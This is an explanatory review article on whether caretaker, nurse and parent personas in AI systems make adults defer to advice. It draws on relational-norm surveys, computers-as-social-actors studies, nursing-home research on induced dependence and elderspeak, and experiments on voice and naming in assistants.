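# Parental and caretaker personas in AI and their effect on adult deference

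## What caretaker personas and deference are

A caretaker persona presents an AI system as someone who looks after the user and may direct them, such as a nurse, a guardian or a parent. Companies build such personas into care robots, health apps and chatbots, and some adults treat general-purpose assistants as carers without any encouragement. Psychologists, roboticists and ethicists want to know whether adults follow advice more readily when it seems to come from a carer, and how doing so affects their judgment and sense of control.

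An AI system could remind an older man to take his tablets in several ways. A neutral reminder might say, "It is eight o'clock. Your evening tablets are due." A nurse persona could say, "Nurse Clara here. I need you to take your tablets now, please." A parent persona could say, "Tablets now, love, and no fuss. You know I only want you well." The versions differ in who seems to be asking and what entitles them to ask. The neutral wording gives the man a fact and lets him draw the conclusion. The nurse wording adds an authority cue, which is a signal, such as a title, a uniform or a tone of voice, that suggests the right or competence to direct others. The parent wording relies on affection and an assumed right to his obedience rather than on expertise, and it makes refusal look ungrateful.

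Role and phrasing change together in these examples, so if the man behaved differently, it would be unclear which of them caused it. Role framing means telling or showing users what social role a system has. A clean experiment varies this framing while keeping the task and the advice exactly the same.

### Who gives a system its role

A role can come from the lab that trains the model, from the operator, or from the user. The lab shapes the model's default character and decides which personas to permit. The operator is a business that builds a product on the model and can set its persona, such as a pharmacy chain that names its app "Nurse Clara" and writes her lines. Users can ask for a role. They can also slip into authority projection, which is treating the system as a superior whose judgment outranks their own, even when no designer intended it.

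Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call such relationships "layered", because a company stands behind the exchange between user and system and can alter how the system behaves. They compare this to parents paying a nanny, who cares for the child and may discipline it within the limits of the contract. Parents who have to dismiss a nanny usually worry about how the child will take it, but a provider has no such built-in concern for its users. One of their cases is Replika, a companion chatbot that stopped returning sexual advances after an update, which distressed some users. A caretaker persona could change just as abruptly. The pharmacy chain could make Clara sterner overnight, or have her recommend a paid service, and the man with the tablets would still see her as the same Clara.

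### Care with and without hierarchy

Why should a request sound different from a parent than from a friend, when both mean well? Earp and colleagues' answer is the Relational Norms model, which describes what people expect of different kinds of relationship. It gives each kind a profile across four "cooperative functions", which are socially accepted ways for two people to solve a recurring problem of getting along:

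- Care is help in response to need, with no expectation of a specific return.
- Transaction is exchange, where both sides keep track of what they give and get.
- Hierarchy coordinates two people who have unequal authority, ideally to the benefit of both.
- Mating covers sexual and romantic partnership.

Norms can call for a function or rule it out, strongly or weakly. A parent and a close friend both owe care, so both ought to turn up when someone is ill. The parent of a young child also has authority and may set the child's bedtime. A friend may plead and nag, but friendship includes no duty to obey, and a friend who gave orders would be overstepping. "Take your tablets now" is therefore an appeal from a friend but an instruction from a parent to a child.

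The data behind the model suggest that Americans expect different things from parents of adults than from parents of young children. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, asked 423 people, representative of the United States by age, race and gender, how far each of 20 relationships ought to serve each function. (The survey had "reciprocity" where the later version of the model has transaction.) On a scale from −100 to 100, the relationship of boss and employee averaged 85 for hierarchy and only 8 for care. When the researchers grouped the relationships by the similarity of their profiles, parents with children under 18 were grouped with teachers and students and with bosses and employees. Parents with adult children were grouped with siblings and other caring family ties. The grouping used all the functions together, so it does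 not isolate authority. Still, it suggests that an AI system that speaks to adults as a parent speaks to a young child is claiming a standing that Americans may not grant even to an adult's own parents.

A nurse fits the scheme less neatly. Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone for their own sake from caring behaviour, which can be a paid service. A nurse may come to care about a patient, but washing and feeding patients is paid work that would normally stop if the pay did. A nurse persona therefore suggests a professional service with some expert authority. Users know that real nurses work for pay, so they have less to misunderstand about a nurse persona than about an AI "friend" or "mother" that requires a subscription.

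The model describes people's expectations without establishing which are right, and Earp and colleagues are explicit that their ethical recommendations need further premises. For example, a few decades ago people expected a good deal of hierarchy between doctors and patients ("doctor knows best"), and now many expect them to share decisions. The model can record both sets of expectations, but choosing between them takes an ethical argument. Likewise, a survey that found most users content with a motherly assistant would not establish that an assistant should be motherly.

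Earp and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can hold authority over anyone. They suggest that if authority requires the capacity to take moral responsibility, a system that gives orders may be like a child bossing around her older siblings, who can play along but have no obligation to obey. They also point out that people may behave as if the authority were real, especially when a system keeps being right. How much of the human pattern carries over to AI is unknown. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) proposed surveys to find out, but left parents off its list of roles to study first because an AI in that role was hard to imagine.

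### Social responses to computers

The expectation that a persona will affect people goes back to an early-1990s finding that people apply social rules to machines. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford University, Nass (1992) reported that experienced computer users judged computers by rules they apply to one another, such as giving praise from others more weight than self-praise.

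In the best-known experiment, published two years later, a desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed messages praising its own performance as a tutor. Some students rated the computer on the same machine, and others rated it on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if the first group were being polite to the computer. The software had no face or voice and never referred to itself as "I". Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass later argued that such reactions are automatic. They reasoned that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so experience with computers should not weaken these reactions.

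Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both gave 5.7. Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them and stop as it becomes ordinary. Heyselaar acknowledges that participants today may instead assume that two computers in one building share data, and so have been polite on both. The original experiment also had only ten people in each group, few enough for a large difference to arise by chance.

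Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) propose a different correction in *Building a Stronger CASA*. They argue that people do react to machines out of habit, but that after decades of practice they may have formed those habits with machines. If so, the man with the tablets may respond to Nurse Clara the way he responds to his satnav.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), which covers 162 studies comparing people's responses to artificial and human partners that performed equally well. People were less generous and less morally engaged towards the artificial partner and held it less responsible, but their trust, task performance and sense of personal agency were broadly comparable. This hints that people may rely on a system about as much as on a person while holding it less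 accountable, which matters when the system acts as a caretaker. However, the searches ended in February 2024, so the review provides little evidence about the chatbots people use now, and results for self-reported trust varied widely between studies.

Labels seem to matter too. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI outperformed humans only when it was labelled as human. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one party decides alone how to split a sum of money. Participants judged a language model's splits less socially appropriate than a human's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply apply human norms to machines. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the classic experiments mostly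 involved one session with a simple machine that kept no memory of the user, so their results may not apply to a persona that remembers a year of conversations with someone. A nurse or parent persona could still have a strong effect on what people do, but the politeness experiments are not enough to show it.

### Compliance, deference, autonomy and the sense of agency

Compliance is doing what another party asks or advises, whatever the reason. The man complies whether he takes his tablets because the message convinced him, because he was about to take them anyway, or because he wants the beeping to stop. Deference is narrower. He defers when he puts another's judgment in place of his own because of who he takes them to be. A rough test is to imagine the same advice, with the same reasons, coming from a kitchen timer. If he would have hesitated to follow it then, but didn't when it came from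 Nurse Clara, some of his compliance was deference.

Research on group pressure distinguishes normative conformity, which is going along to fit in or avoid disapproval, from informational conformity, which is treating others' views as evidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies this distinction to AI advisers. A parent persona could produce normative conformity without any deference. A user who goes along while thinking "I know better, but she'll go on at me" has kept his own judgment but has not acted on it.

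People can defer to a system that has no formal title. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) draw on their earlier studies of advance care planning, in which people record their wishes for a time when they can no longer decide. Participants were wary of systems that seemed to "improve" those wishes. Sim and Choo conclude that authority often arose from how people perceived the system, even though no one had granted it any. In this way, a persona can suggest formal authority, which comes from a role, without having real authority, which is control over outcomes such as rewards and penalties.

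Deference can be reasonable. Most people, for example, should defer to a pharmacist about which drugs interact. Deference is unwarranted when someone follows wrong advice, or advice that conflicts with their own values, because of its source.

Autonomy is acting from reasons and values that one endorses as one's own, and it is compatible with a good deal of deference. A woman who uses an app to tell her when to take her pills because she knows she is forgetful acts on her own values each time she obeys it. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, which psychologists measure with ratings or timing tasks. A person can have either without the other. A smooth, affectionate persona might steer a user for months without her feeling steered. She might also feel bossed about by a blunt persona even though she is doing exactly what she wanted. A study that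 finds no change in users' sense of agency therefore doesn't show that their autonomy is unchanged.

### Measuring whether people defer to the right advice

Counting how often people obey cannot separate good deference from bad. Researchers on human-AI decisions therefore look at whether people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats as the core of appropriate reliance. A simple measure of this is

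D = P(follow | advice right) − P(follow | advice wrong)

where P(follow | advice right) is the share of right advice that people follow, and the second term is the same share for wrong advice. Someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong scores 100 points. Someone who follows everything scores zero, as does someone who follows nothing, so the two rates need reporting alongside D.

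Suppose an experimenter gives two groups identical advice, some of it wrong on purpose, and changes only the framing. The figures here are invented.

| Framing | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | D | Compliance if half the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |
| Caretaker | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 70% |

The caretaker framing raised compliance with correct advice by 15 points and with wrong advice by 25 points. The 25-point rise indicates unwarranted deference. Judgment got worse, but an operator who tracked only compliance would see a 20-point overall increase and consider the persona a success.

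Whether users end up worse off depends on how often the advice is right. If following wrong advice does as much harm as ignoring right advice, the caretaker framing in this example leaves users better off on average when more than 62.5% of the advice is right, since the 15-point gain and the 25-point loss balance at that rate. If following wrong advice does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 87%. A defender of caretaker personas can therefore accept a fall in D and still favour the persona for a well-tested medication reminder, though a critic can reply that the same users are less protected when the reminder is wrong.

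*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement with an AI system does not establish reliance on it, because people may have reached the same view unaided. Experimenters can address this by recording each person's decision before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four categories. People who start out right and get wrong advice have over-relied if they switch and shown correct self-reliance if they don't. People who start out wrong and get right advice have shown correct reliance on the AI if they switch and misplaced self-reliance if they don't. With these counts for each framing, an experimenter can see whether a persona led people to abandon correct decisions.

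D can also be measured only when a choice has a correct answer, and many of the choices a caretaker might press on an adult don't have one. For example, whether an 85-year-old should put up with drowsiness for lower blood pressure depends on how she wants to live. In such cases, researchers would have to ask her first what matters to her, and then see whether the persona led her to choose against it.

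## What nursing-home studies show about care and independence

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how different styles of nursing-home care affect residents. Their work is close human evidence on how a caretaker persona might affect adults' independence, meaning how much they decide and do for themselves. It is less useful on deference, because the researchers recorded what residents did and how they felt but did not test whether residents would follow bad advice.

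### Who is responsible for the residents

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes the best-known experiment, which compared similar residents on two floors of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The administrator gave a talk on each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator stressed that residents were responsible for themselves. They could make certain choices, such as where to meet guests, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. The staff made the decisions there and looked after the residents' plants.

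Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more than those on the second in alertness, active participation and general well-being. Self-reported happiness rose slightly on the fourth floor and fell slightly on the second, a statistically significant difference, according to the World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* on the study. However, only 45 residents, about half the sample, reported their happiness.

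The researchers assigned the talks to floors at random, but only once. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Hall raises the possibility that the fourth floor happened to have kinder staff or more sunshine. If so, the talk would get credit for their effects. The message, the choices and the plant also changed together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

A more serious gap for understanding caretaker personas is that the study had no floor without a talk. It therefore can't separate any harm from being told "we are responsible for you" from any benefit of being told "you are responsible for yourself". Langer and Rodin described nursing homes as places where residents make almost no decisions, so the second-floor talk probably told residents what they already knew. If so, most of the difference came from adding responsibility on the fourth floor, and the study is only indirect evidence that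 a caretaking message reduces independence.

### The follow-up and its correction

Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the residents who had been responsible for themselves more favourably, but the study became famous for the difference in deaths. In the group responsible for themselves, 7 of 47 residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of 44 in the other group (30%). They reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, and chance alone would produce a score that large less than twice in a thousand tries.

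The calculation was wrong, and a year later the journal printed a correction that reduced the z-score to about 1.74 and described the result as "only marginally significant". Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, found a p-value of .08 for the corrected result, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about eight times in a hundred. He also ran a more common test on the raw counts, and the result again fell short of the usual threshold of five in a hundred.

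With only 20 deaths, the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none, so Hall's conclusion that there was "no true effect on mortality" is also too strong. But the evidence for a benefit is even weaker than the corrected figure suggests, because these tests assume that the 91 residents were randomly assigned one by one, when the study randomly assigned only two floors.

The correction has had little effect on the study's reputation. Hall counted more than 900 works citing the original paper and possibly as few as three citing the correction. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), a profile of Langer, still listed longer life among the results three decades later.

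### Helping people until they do worse

Avorn and Langer (1982), in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, ran a better-controlled test of a narrower question. They randomly assigned 72 residents (average age 78) to three groups and tested everyone on a simple jigsaw puzzle before and after the training period. One group had four sessions of extensive help with the puzzle, the second had four sessions of verbal encouragement with very little help, and the third had no sessions.

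The encouraged residents completed more of the puzzle than before, and the helped residents completed less. The helped residents also completed less than residents who had received no training (P = 0.03). The three groups ranked in the same order for speed. Helped residents found the task harder than encouraged residents (P = 0.02) and tended to be less confident (P = 0.06).

The third group makes this study more informative than the one in Connecticut. Practice could explain why encouraged residents did better than helped ones, since they had done more of the puzzle themselves, but not why residents who had four sessions of help did worse than those who had none. Avorn and Langer put this down to "learned helplessness", in which people stop trying after learning that their own efforts make no difference. A milder explanation is that the helped residents may have learned to expect help and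 waited for it during the final test. That habit might disappear once they realised that no one would help them.

The five P values that Avorn and Langer gave for differences between groups run from 0.02 to 0.06. None would remain significant after a strict correction for five comparisons, though all five differences are in the same direction. The puzzle was also a small, artificial task, and the study doesn't establish that helping someone to dress for a year has the same effect as helping with a jigsaw four times.

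### How staff can reward dependence

Psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied how unneeded help arises in ordinary care. During morning care, observers noted what each resident did and what the staff did next. They counted a resident washing her own face as independent behavior and waiting for an aide to wash it as dependent behavior.

*Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) describes a ward where six staff cared for 48 residents. Staff almost always helped when residents acted dependently, but most often did not respond when residents did something for themselves. *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) reports on 1,428 acts by 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. In that study, staff followed residents' independent acts with support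 for dependence, such as taking over, more often than with support for independence.

Baltes and her colleagues interpreted these patterns through reinforcement, the process by which a rewarding consequence makes people more likely to repeat what they did just before it. With an invented resident, the loop would run like this:

1. A woman buttons her own cardigan. Nobody reacts, or an aide takes over halfway.
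2. Another morning she sits with the cardigan undone. An aide comes, does up the buttons and chats with her.
3. She enjoys the company, so she is more likely to wait the next day.
4. With less practice she becomes slower. The aide decides that she can't manage and steps in sooner, which gives her even less practice.

The observations directly support the first two steps. The third is a reasonable inference, because earlier work had found that changing the consequences of residents' behaviour could change how independently they acted. The fourth is the least certain. In *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, Baltes and colleagues (1983) observed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. They found the same one-sided responses from the people around the residents, but the residents' own behaviour changed little between occasions. If the loop had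 still been getting stronger, residents should have become more dependent over those months. It may have already had its full effect before the study began, or residents may have had their own reasons to keep doing things for themselves. Barton and colleagues suspected that residents had such reasons, because independent acts were their most common behaviour even though staff rarely encouraged them.

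This can happen even when staff don't believe that residents are helpless. Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade (2026), in *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, retell an observation by Janet Gelein, a researcher and nurse practitioner who was feeding a resident called Emily. Gelein began to wonder whether Emily needed feeding. She put the spoon in Emily's hand, guided it a few times, then set some pudding in front of her, and Emily ate the whole dish by herself. When the staff and managers heard about this, they replied, "yes, we know, but we don't have time", because feeding Emily was quicker than waiting for her to feed herself.

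### Elderspeak and resistance to care

Carers can also signal dependence through elderspeak, a way of speaking to older adults that resembles baby talk. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026), a perspective article in *npj Dementia*, reports that researchers have found it in nearly one in four utterances to older people and in two out of three nursing-home conversations. The article also reviews the effects of elderspeak's individual features.

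| Part of elderspeak | Example | Effects García describes |
|---|---|---|
| High pitch and exaggerated intonation | A sing-song "All done!" | Hinders comprehension and raises stress in some listeners, though others find it supportive |
| Slow pace | Long pauses between phrases | Can help people who process speech slowly |
| Pet names | "Sweetie", "dear" | Can add to the impression that the speaker is treating an adult as a child |
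| "We" for "you" | "We need to take our medicine" | Can feel patronising, especially in early dementia |
| Simplified grammar | Short sentences with one instruction each | Makes directions and instructions easier to follow |

Kristine Williams and colleagues coded what nursing-home staff said to residents with dementia and how the residents reacted a moment later. Residents were about twice as likely to resist care, for example by pushing a carer's hand away, after hearing elderspeak. According to a summary on the parenting site Artful Parent, they resisted about one time in four after ordinary adult speech and more than one time in two after elderspeak.

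One possible cause is reactance, the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened. But the resident's distress could also prompt the aide's speech. An aide may start cooing to calm an upset resident, who may then lash out because she was already upset. Coding the speech that precedes the reaction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the resident may have been upset before the aide spoke.

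Training studies can help show whether elderspeak causes resistance to care, because they change how staff talk and track what follows. García describes a programme by Clarissa Shaw, Williams and Yelena Perkhounkova that taught staff to recognise elderspeak and replace it with neutral intonation, "you" instead of "we", and explanations at a slower but adult pace. Staff then completed care tasks with less disruption and relied less on antipsychotic drugs. This makes it more likely that the speech itself causes some of the resistance, though staff who learn to talk differently may also become more patient in other ways.

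These results are discouraging for a designer who hopes that a motherly tone will make people comply. Elderspeak may also reduce the speaker's authority. *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* reviews research in which observers rated nurses who used it as less respectful, less competent and less caring.

### When simple speech helps

Researchers disagree about how much of elderspeak to condemn. Shaw, Gordon and Williams (2020) reviewed 83 articles in *Understanding Elderspeak* and found that studies conflicted on whether it helps or hinders comprehension, partly because they defined and manipulated it differently. For example, two experiments on elderspeak could get opposite results if one shortened sentences and the other raised the pitch.

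García distinguishes the individual speech cues but argues that listeners judge them together, and that intonation largely decides how they interpret the rest. A short sentence comes across as help with a task when spoken in a normal voice, but in a sing-song voice it suggests that the speaker thinks the listener is incapable. He derives testable predictions from this, such as that simpler grammar will improve comprehension and cooperation only when the intonation stays neutral. The article presents no new data, and this central prediction is still a hypothesis.

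A post about the article, *Talking to older adults*, contrasts a neutral instruction, "Please lift your arm so I can check your blood pressure," with an elderspeak version, "Okay sweetie, let's lift our arm now, nice and easy." The elderspeak version also leaves out the reason, which may matter as much as the pet name. A patient who isn't told why the nurse wants her arm can only decide whether to agree based on who is asking.

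The most helpful way to speak also depends on the listener. García suggests that people with early dementia still notice and resent "we" and a sing-song tone, but that in severe dementia the same cues may hold someone's attention or help them start an action. Most older adults don't have dementia, and many will not want to be spoken to this way. KFF Health News' *The New Old Age* describes aides at an assisted living facility near Cleveland who infuriated a blind woman's daughter by calling the woman, who was in her 80s, "honey babe" and putting her hair up in pigtails. The same article quotes the owner of a home-care company in Ohio who tells her aides to use "Mr." or "Mrs." until a client invites them to use a first name. Her rule leaves the choice with the client, and a company could easily apply it to an app.

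### Care that supports and care that controls

Adults can still benefit from care, and self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, offers a way to tell helpful care from harmful care. It holds that people of any age need autonomy, competence (the sense of being capable) and relatedness (closeness to others). Autonomy here means only the experience of acting willingly.

On this theory, care supports autonomy when the carer listens, explains and offers real choices. It becomes controlling when the carer uses pressure or guilt, or ignores what people want, even if the amount of help is the same. Suppose a woman can no longer bathe alone. One aide asks whether she would like her bath before or after breakfast, and hands her the flannel for the parts she can reach. Another announces that it is bath time and washes her from head to foot. The second aide has taken away her choice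 of when to bathe and has done washing she could have done herself, which is the kind of excess help that Avorn and Langer tested.

Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, pooled the research on residents of aged-care homes. Residents who experienced more autonomy did better on measures of well-being, with a correlation of 0.33 across 18 studies, which is fairly large for research of this kind. The correlation between feeling controlled and well-being was smaller and less consistent, at −0.16. Neither correlation establishes a cause, because healthier or more cheerful residents may feel freer, and staff may give them more choices. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials. Interventions built around autonomy reduced anxiety in one and increased physical activity in the other.

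Their most useful idea for judging caretaker personas is "autonomous reliance", which means accepting help willingly. People seem to rely on others more willingly when those others respect their choices, and researchers have found this pattern in children with their parents, in couples and in close friends. Some of the home-care clients in *Older adults' experiences of self-determination when needing homecare services* said they felt independent even though staff did a lot for them. So a caring system can respect people without doing less for them. Nurse Clara, the medication app, could explain why the tablets are due, offer to remind the man again after dinner if the timing allows, and accept a refusal without reproach.

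### What carries over to a machine

Nursing-home staff have real authority over residents. Dannefer and colleagues describe conventional nursing homes as total institutions, places where people live their whole lives on a schedule that others set. Staff largely decide when residents get up, when they eat and where they sit. A chatbot usually controls none of this, and its user can close the window. If the man ignores Nurse Clara, he misses his tablets, as he would if he ignored an alarm clock, but the chatbot can't make him wait for breakfast.

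Any argument from Langer and Rodin's experiment to AI is weakened by the staff's actual control over the residents. When the administrator told residents on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them, it was true, and the staff went on making the decisions. If a chatbot tells a user to "leave everything to me", the user's day may not change at all. The experiment doesn't show what effect the administrator's words would have had without the staff's control.

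The jigsaw result depends only on a helper taking over a task, not on such power, and AI assistants take over tasks all the time. A widower who has an assistant handle every letter from his bank may become less able to deal with the bank himself, and less sure that he could. This matters only if he will ever need or want to. An assistant with no persona would pose the same risk, because the risk comes from taking over the task. A parental persona would add to it only if it led the assistant to take over more, or led users to let it.

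Baltes's loop applies only partly to chatbots. An aide may feed Emily because it is quicker than letting her feed herself, but a chatbot is never short of time, so it doesn't have that reason to take over. It also answers whatever users send, including messages about things they managed alone. But people who solve a problem themselves often have no reason to write, so most of the attention they get from the chatbot may still follow requests for help. It is unknown how rewarding that attention is compared with ten minutes of an aide's company.

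The wording of elderspeak, such as "sweetie" and "our tablets", is the easiest part for a language model to copy. Text has no pitch or pace, so it lacks the cue that García considers most harmful, although a synthetic voice can restore it. Resistance would also look different, because a nursing-home resident who can't leave pushes the hand away, while an app's user can stop opening it. An operator who measured compliance only among the remaining users would be counting people who liked being called "sweetie", or didn't mind it, and could easily conclude that the tone worked.

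The comparison with nursing homes is much closer when a machine is part of the care. A nursing home could use a robot to deliver reminders and report refusals to the staff, or a family could install a system that a confused parent cannot switch off. Refusing would then have consequences, and the machine would carry the real authority of the staff or family whether it spoke as a nurse, spoke as a mother, or had no persona at all.

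## How a voice signals authority or care

If the pharmacy chain lets Nurse Clara speak aloud, it has to choose her voice. She could sound young or middle-aged, brisk or soothing, and she could introduce herself as a nurse or only as Clara. Researchers have tested most of these options on voice assistants, usually by asking people to rate the assistant or say what they would do. But two teams, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Leiden University in the Netherlands, recorded the choices people actually made after hearing the assistant.

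Expertise and care give a listener different reasons to follow advice. The man with the tablets may conclude that Clara's advice is right if she sounds expert. A caring voice may convince him that she wants what is good for him, but she could want that and still be wrong about the dose. The most useful experiments here change only one of these impressions, but they are rare.

### Pitch, speed, loudness and intonation

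Designers tend to expect a slow, deep voice to sound authoritative and a higher one to sound friendly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from these expectations when they made female Mandarin voices with a commercial speech engine for *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*. They also measured the recordings, and the results did not fit the expectations neatly.

| Voice | Average pitch (Hz) | Pitch variation (Hz) | Loudness (dB) | Speed (sound onsets per second) | Clearness of tone (dB) |
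|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 248 | 39 | 67.9 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Authoritative | 238 | 43 | 69.2 | 4.0 | 11.7 |
| Friendly | 225 | 45 | 68.3 | 3.9 | 17.2 |
| Emotional | 323 | 51 | 69.5 | 4.0 | 12.1 |

Clearness of tone is the ratio of musical sound to noise in a voice, and it falls when someone sounds hoarse or breathy. The friendly voice was lower in pitch than the authoritative one, about as slow, and almost equally loud. The most obvious difference was that the authoritative voice was rougher. Even so, 24 listeners who heard the recordings without any text identified which of six styles was intended 72% of the time, so they must have relied on more than average pitch and speed. In interviews after the main experiment, participants talked most about intonation, the rise and fall of the voice, and seldom about pitch or loudness.

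In *Finding its Voice*, Hsu, Khoo and colleagues varied only the pitch of a synthetic female voice, using one voice per country. They raised it by a quarter to sound like a child and lowered it by a quarter to sound like a man. People aged 65 and over, 225 in the United States and 466 in Japan, watched a video of a small robot inviting them to exercise. The Americans rated the female voice as more knowledgeable than the child's. But willingness to take the robot's suggestions differed by country, not by voice. On a six-point scale, Americans averaged 4.2 for exercise suggestions and 4.0 for meal suggestions, compared with 3.3 and 3.1 in Japan. Some of that gap may come from recruitment, since the Americans were found through a website that pays people for small online tasks.

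None of these experiments isolated loudness, so its effect on deference is unknown.

### What people chose after hearing an authoritative voice

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 36 young Chinese adults used a website that imitated voice shopping and question-answering. In one task, participants heard several options, one of which the researchers had preselected as the target, and clicked on one. In the question-answering version the target was false, so choosing it because of the voice would be unwarranted deference.

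When the authoritative voice read the false answer, the share of participants who chose it rose from 22.7% to 77.3%. In the shopping version, the share choosing the target product rose from 2.9% to 35.3%, and to 61.7% when the researchers exaggerated the voice. Zhang and colleagues describe the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%, but that figure is so large mainly because almost nobody chose the product at first. The gain of 59 percentage points is still very large for a change of voice.

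The effect may have little to do with authority, though. If the assistant read the other options neutrally, as the method seems to imply, any unusual voice would have made the target stand out, and participants may have taken the change of voice as a hint. The other results fit this explanation. The emotional voice raised choices of the false answer just as much, from 27.2% to 81.8%. The friendly voice, whose tone was about as clear as the neutral voice's, raised them least, from 34.8% to 55.9%.

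A separate task, in which participants rated their trust in false statements on a seven-point scale, is less open to this objection. The friendly voice lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and one participant complained that it sounded too casual for the subject. An urgent voice lowered trust more, from 4.78 to 3.85. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the authoritative voice in this task, so its effect on trust in a single statement is unknown. But the friendly voice raised trust from 3.29 to 3.85 when the assistant was discouraging returns and bad reviews in the shop. Friendliness seems to increase trust when someone is selling but reduce it when they are stating facts, and a medication reminder involves some persuasion as well as facts.

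The labels also don't clearly separate care from expertise. An authoritative voice could belong to an expert or a boss. One participant said the emotional voice made it seem that the speaker "genuinely cared about my understanding", so that voice may have worked partly by suggesting care.

### Human and synthetic speech

Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, gave 163 people an online quiz of 20 general-knowledge questions. After each answer, an assistant commented, and participants could then change their answer. One group read the comments, another heard them in a robotic voice that came with Apple's computers, and a third heard them from an actor who sometimes added an "oh" or "uhm".

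The assistant's comments were true but often misleading. One question printed with *Trust Me on This One* asks how many rings the Olympic flag has. The assistant pointed out that the rings represent the continents, and then that there are seven continents, but the flag has five rings.

People changed 19% of their answers after reading the assistant's comments, 23% after hearing them in a robotic voice and 30% after hearing them from an actor. Only the difference between text and the actor was statistically significant. Expertise doesn't explain this difference, since the assistant had no title and the comments were the same, and nothing in the set-up suggested care. The "uhm" would, if anything, have made the speaker seem less sure. People may pay more attention to a human voice, or find it ruder to ignore.

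The quiz also can't show whether judgment got worse. Some comments pointed towards the right answer. For example, when people picked Asia as the continent with the most countries, one comment told them that Africa has 54. Schreuter and colleagues counted every changed answer, whether the change was an improvement or a mistake. They had no group that answered twice without a comment, so people might have made some of the changes anyway.

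*How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* (Voorveld and Araujo, 2020) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers asked 180 adults to imagine having eight friends to dinner and asking a virtual assistant which chocolate to buy for a dessert. The assistant recommended an invented brand, and participants rated how likely they were to follow the recommendation on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.63 for people who read it on a phone, 4.47 for those who heard it from a phone, and 3.97 for those who heard it from a smart speaker. Only the difference between reading it on a phone and hearing it from a smart speaker was significant.

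The smart speaker, rather than speech itself, may have put people off. Participants who heard the recommendation from the speaker were more worried about security than those who heard it from a phone. The voice was also synthetic, and in the Leiden quiz the synthetic voice had no clear advantage over text either. Both experiments fit the idea that speech makes people more compliant only when it sounds human.

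### A name and a profession

Voorveld and Araujo also gave half of their participants an assistant called Charlie and the other half one called "the virtual assistant". The name Charlie alone raised stated willingness to follow the recommendation from 4.15 to 4.56 and lowered concern about autonomy from 4.02 to 3.48. They measured this concern by asking participants whether they worried that the assistant would influence their decisions, limit their freedom of choice or make them dependent.

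People who met Charlie were as aware that the recommendation was a sales pitch, and possibly a little more so. A name might therefore make adults more willing to follow a system's advice and less worried about its influence, even when they recognize a sales pitch. Concern about autonomy was not significantly correlated with willingness to follow the advice, so the experiment doesn't show that people were more willing because they were less worried. It measured intentions about an imaginary dessert, and the name effects were modest (p = 0.04 for willingness and 0.02 for concern). The name "Charlie" suggests neither a qualification nor affection, so the result can't be attributed to expertise or care.

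A job title is a more specific signal of authority than a voice. Zhong and Ma (2022), in *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, tested the effect of a title on 106 people aged 61 to 84 in the Chinese city of Panzhihua. Participants asked scripted questions about diet, exercise and illness, and a researcher secretly played recorded answers. Each participant met two assistants with the same young woman's voice and the same answers. "Xiao Li" had an ordinary job, while "Doctor Li" had a medical one, with a card giving her title and workplace and a cartoon portrait in a doctor's uniform.

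On five-point scales, participants rated Doctor Li higher than Xiao Li for trust in her ability (4.25 against 3.78) and for integrity (4.32 against 3.83). One participant explained that "she graduated from a medical university and has experience", although Doctor Li was a recording with no degree or experience. Two others saw no difference between them because their answers were much the same.

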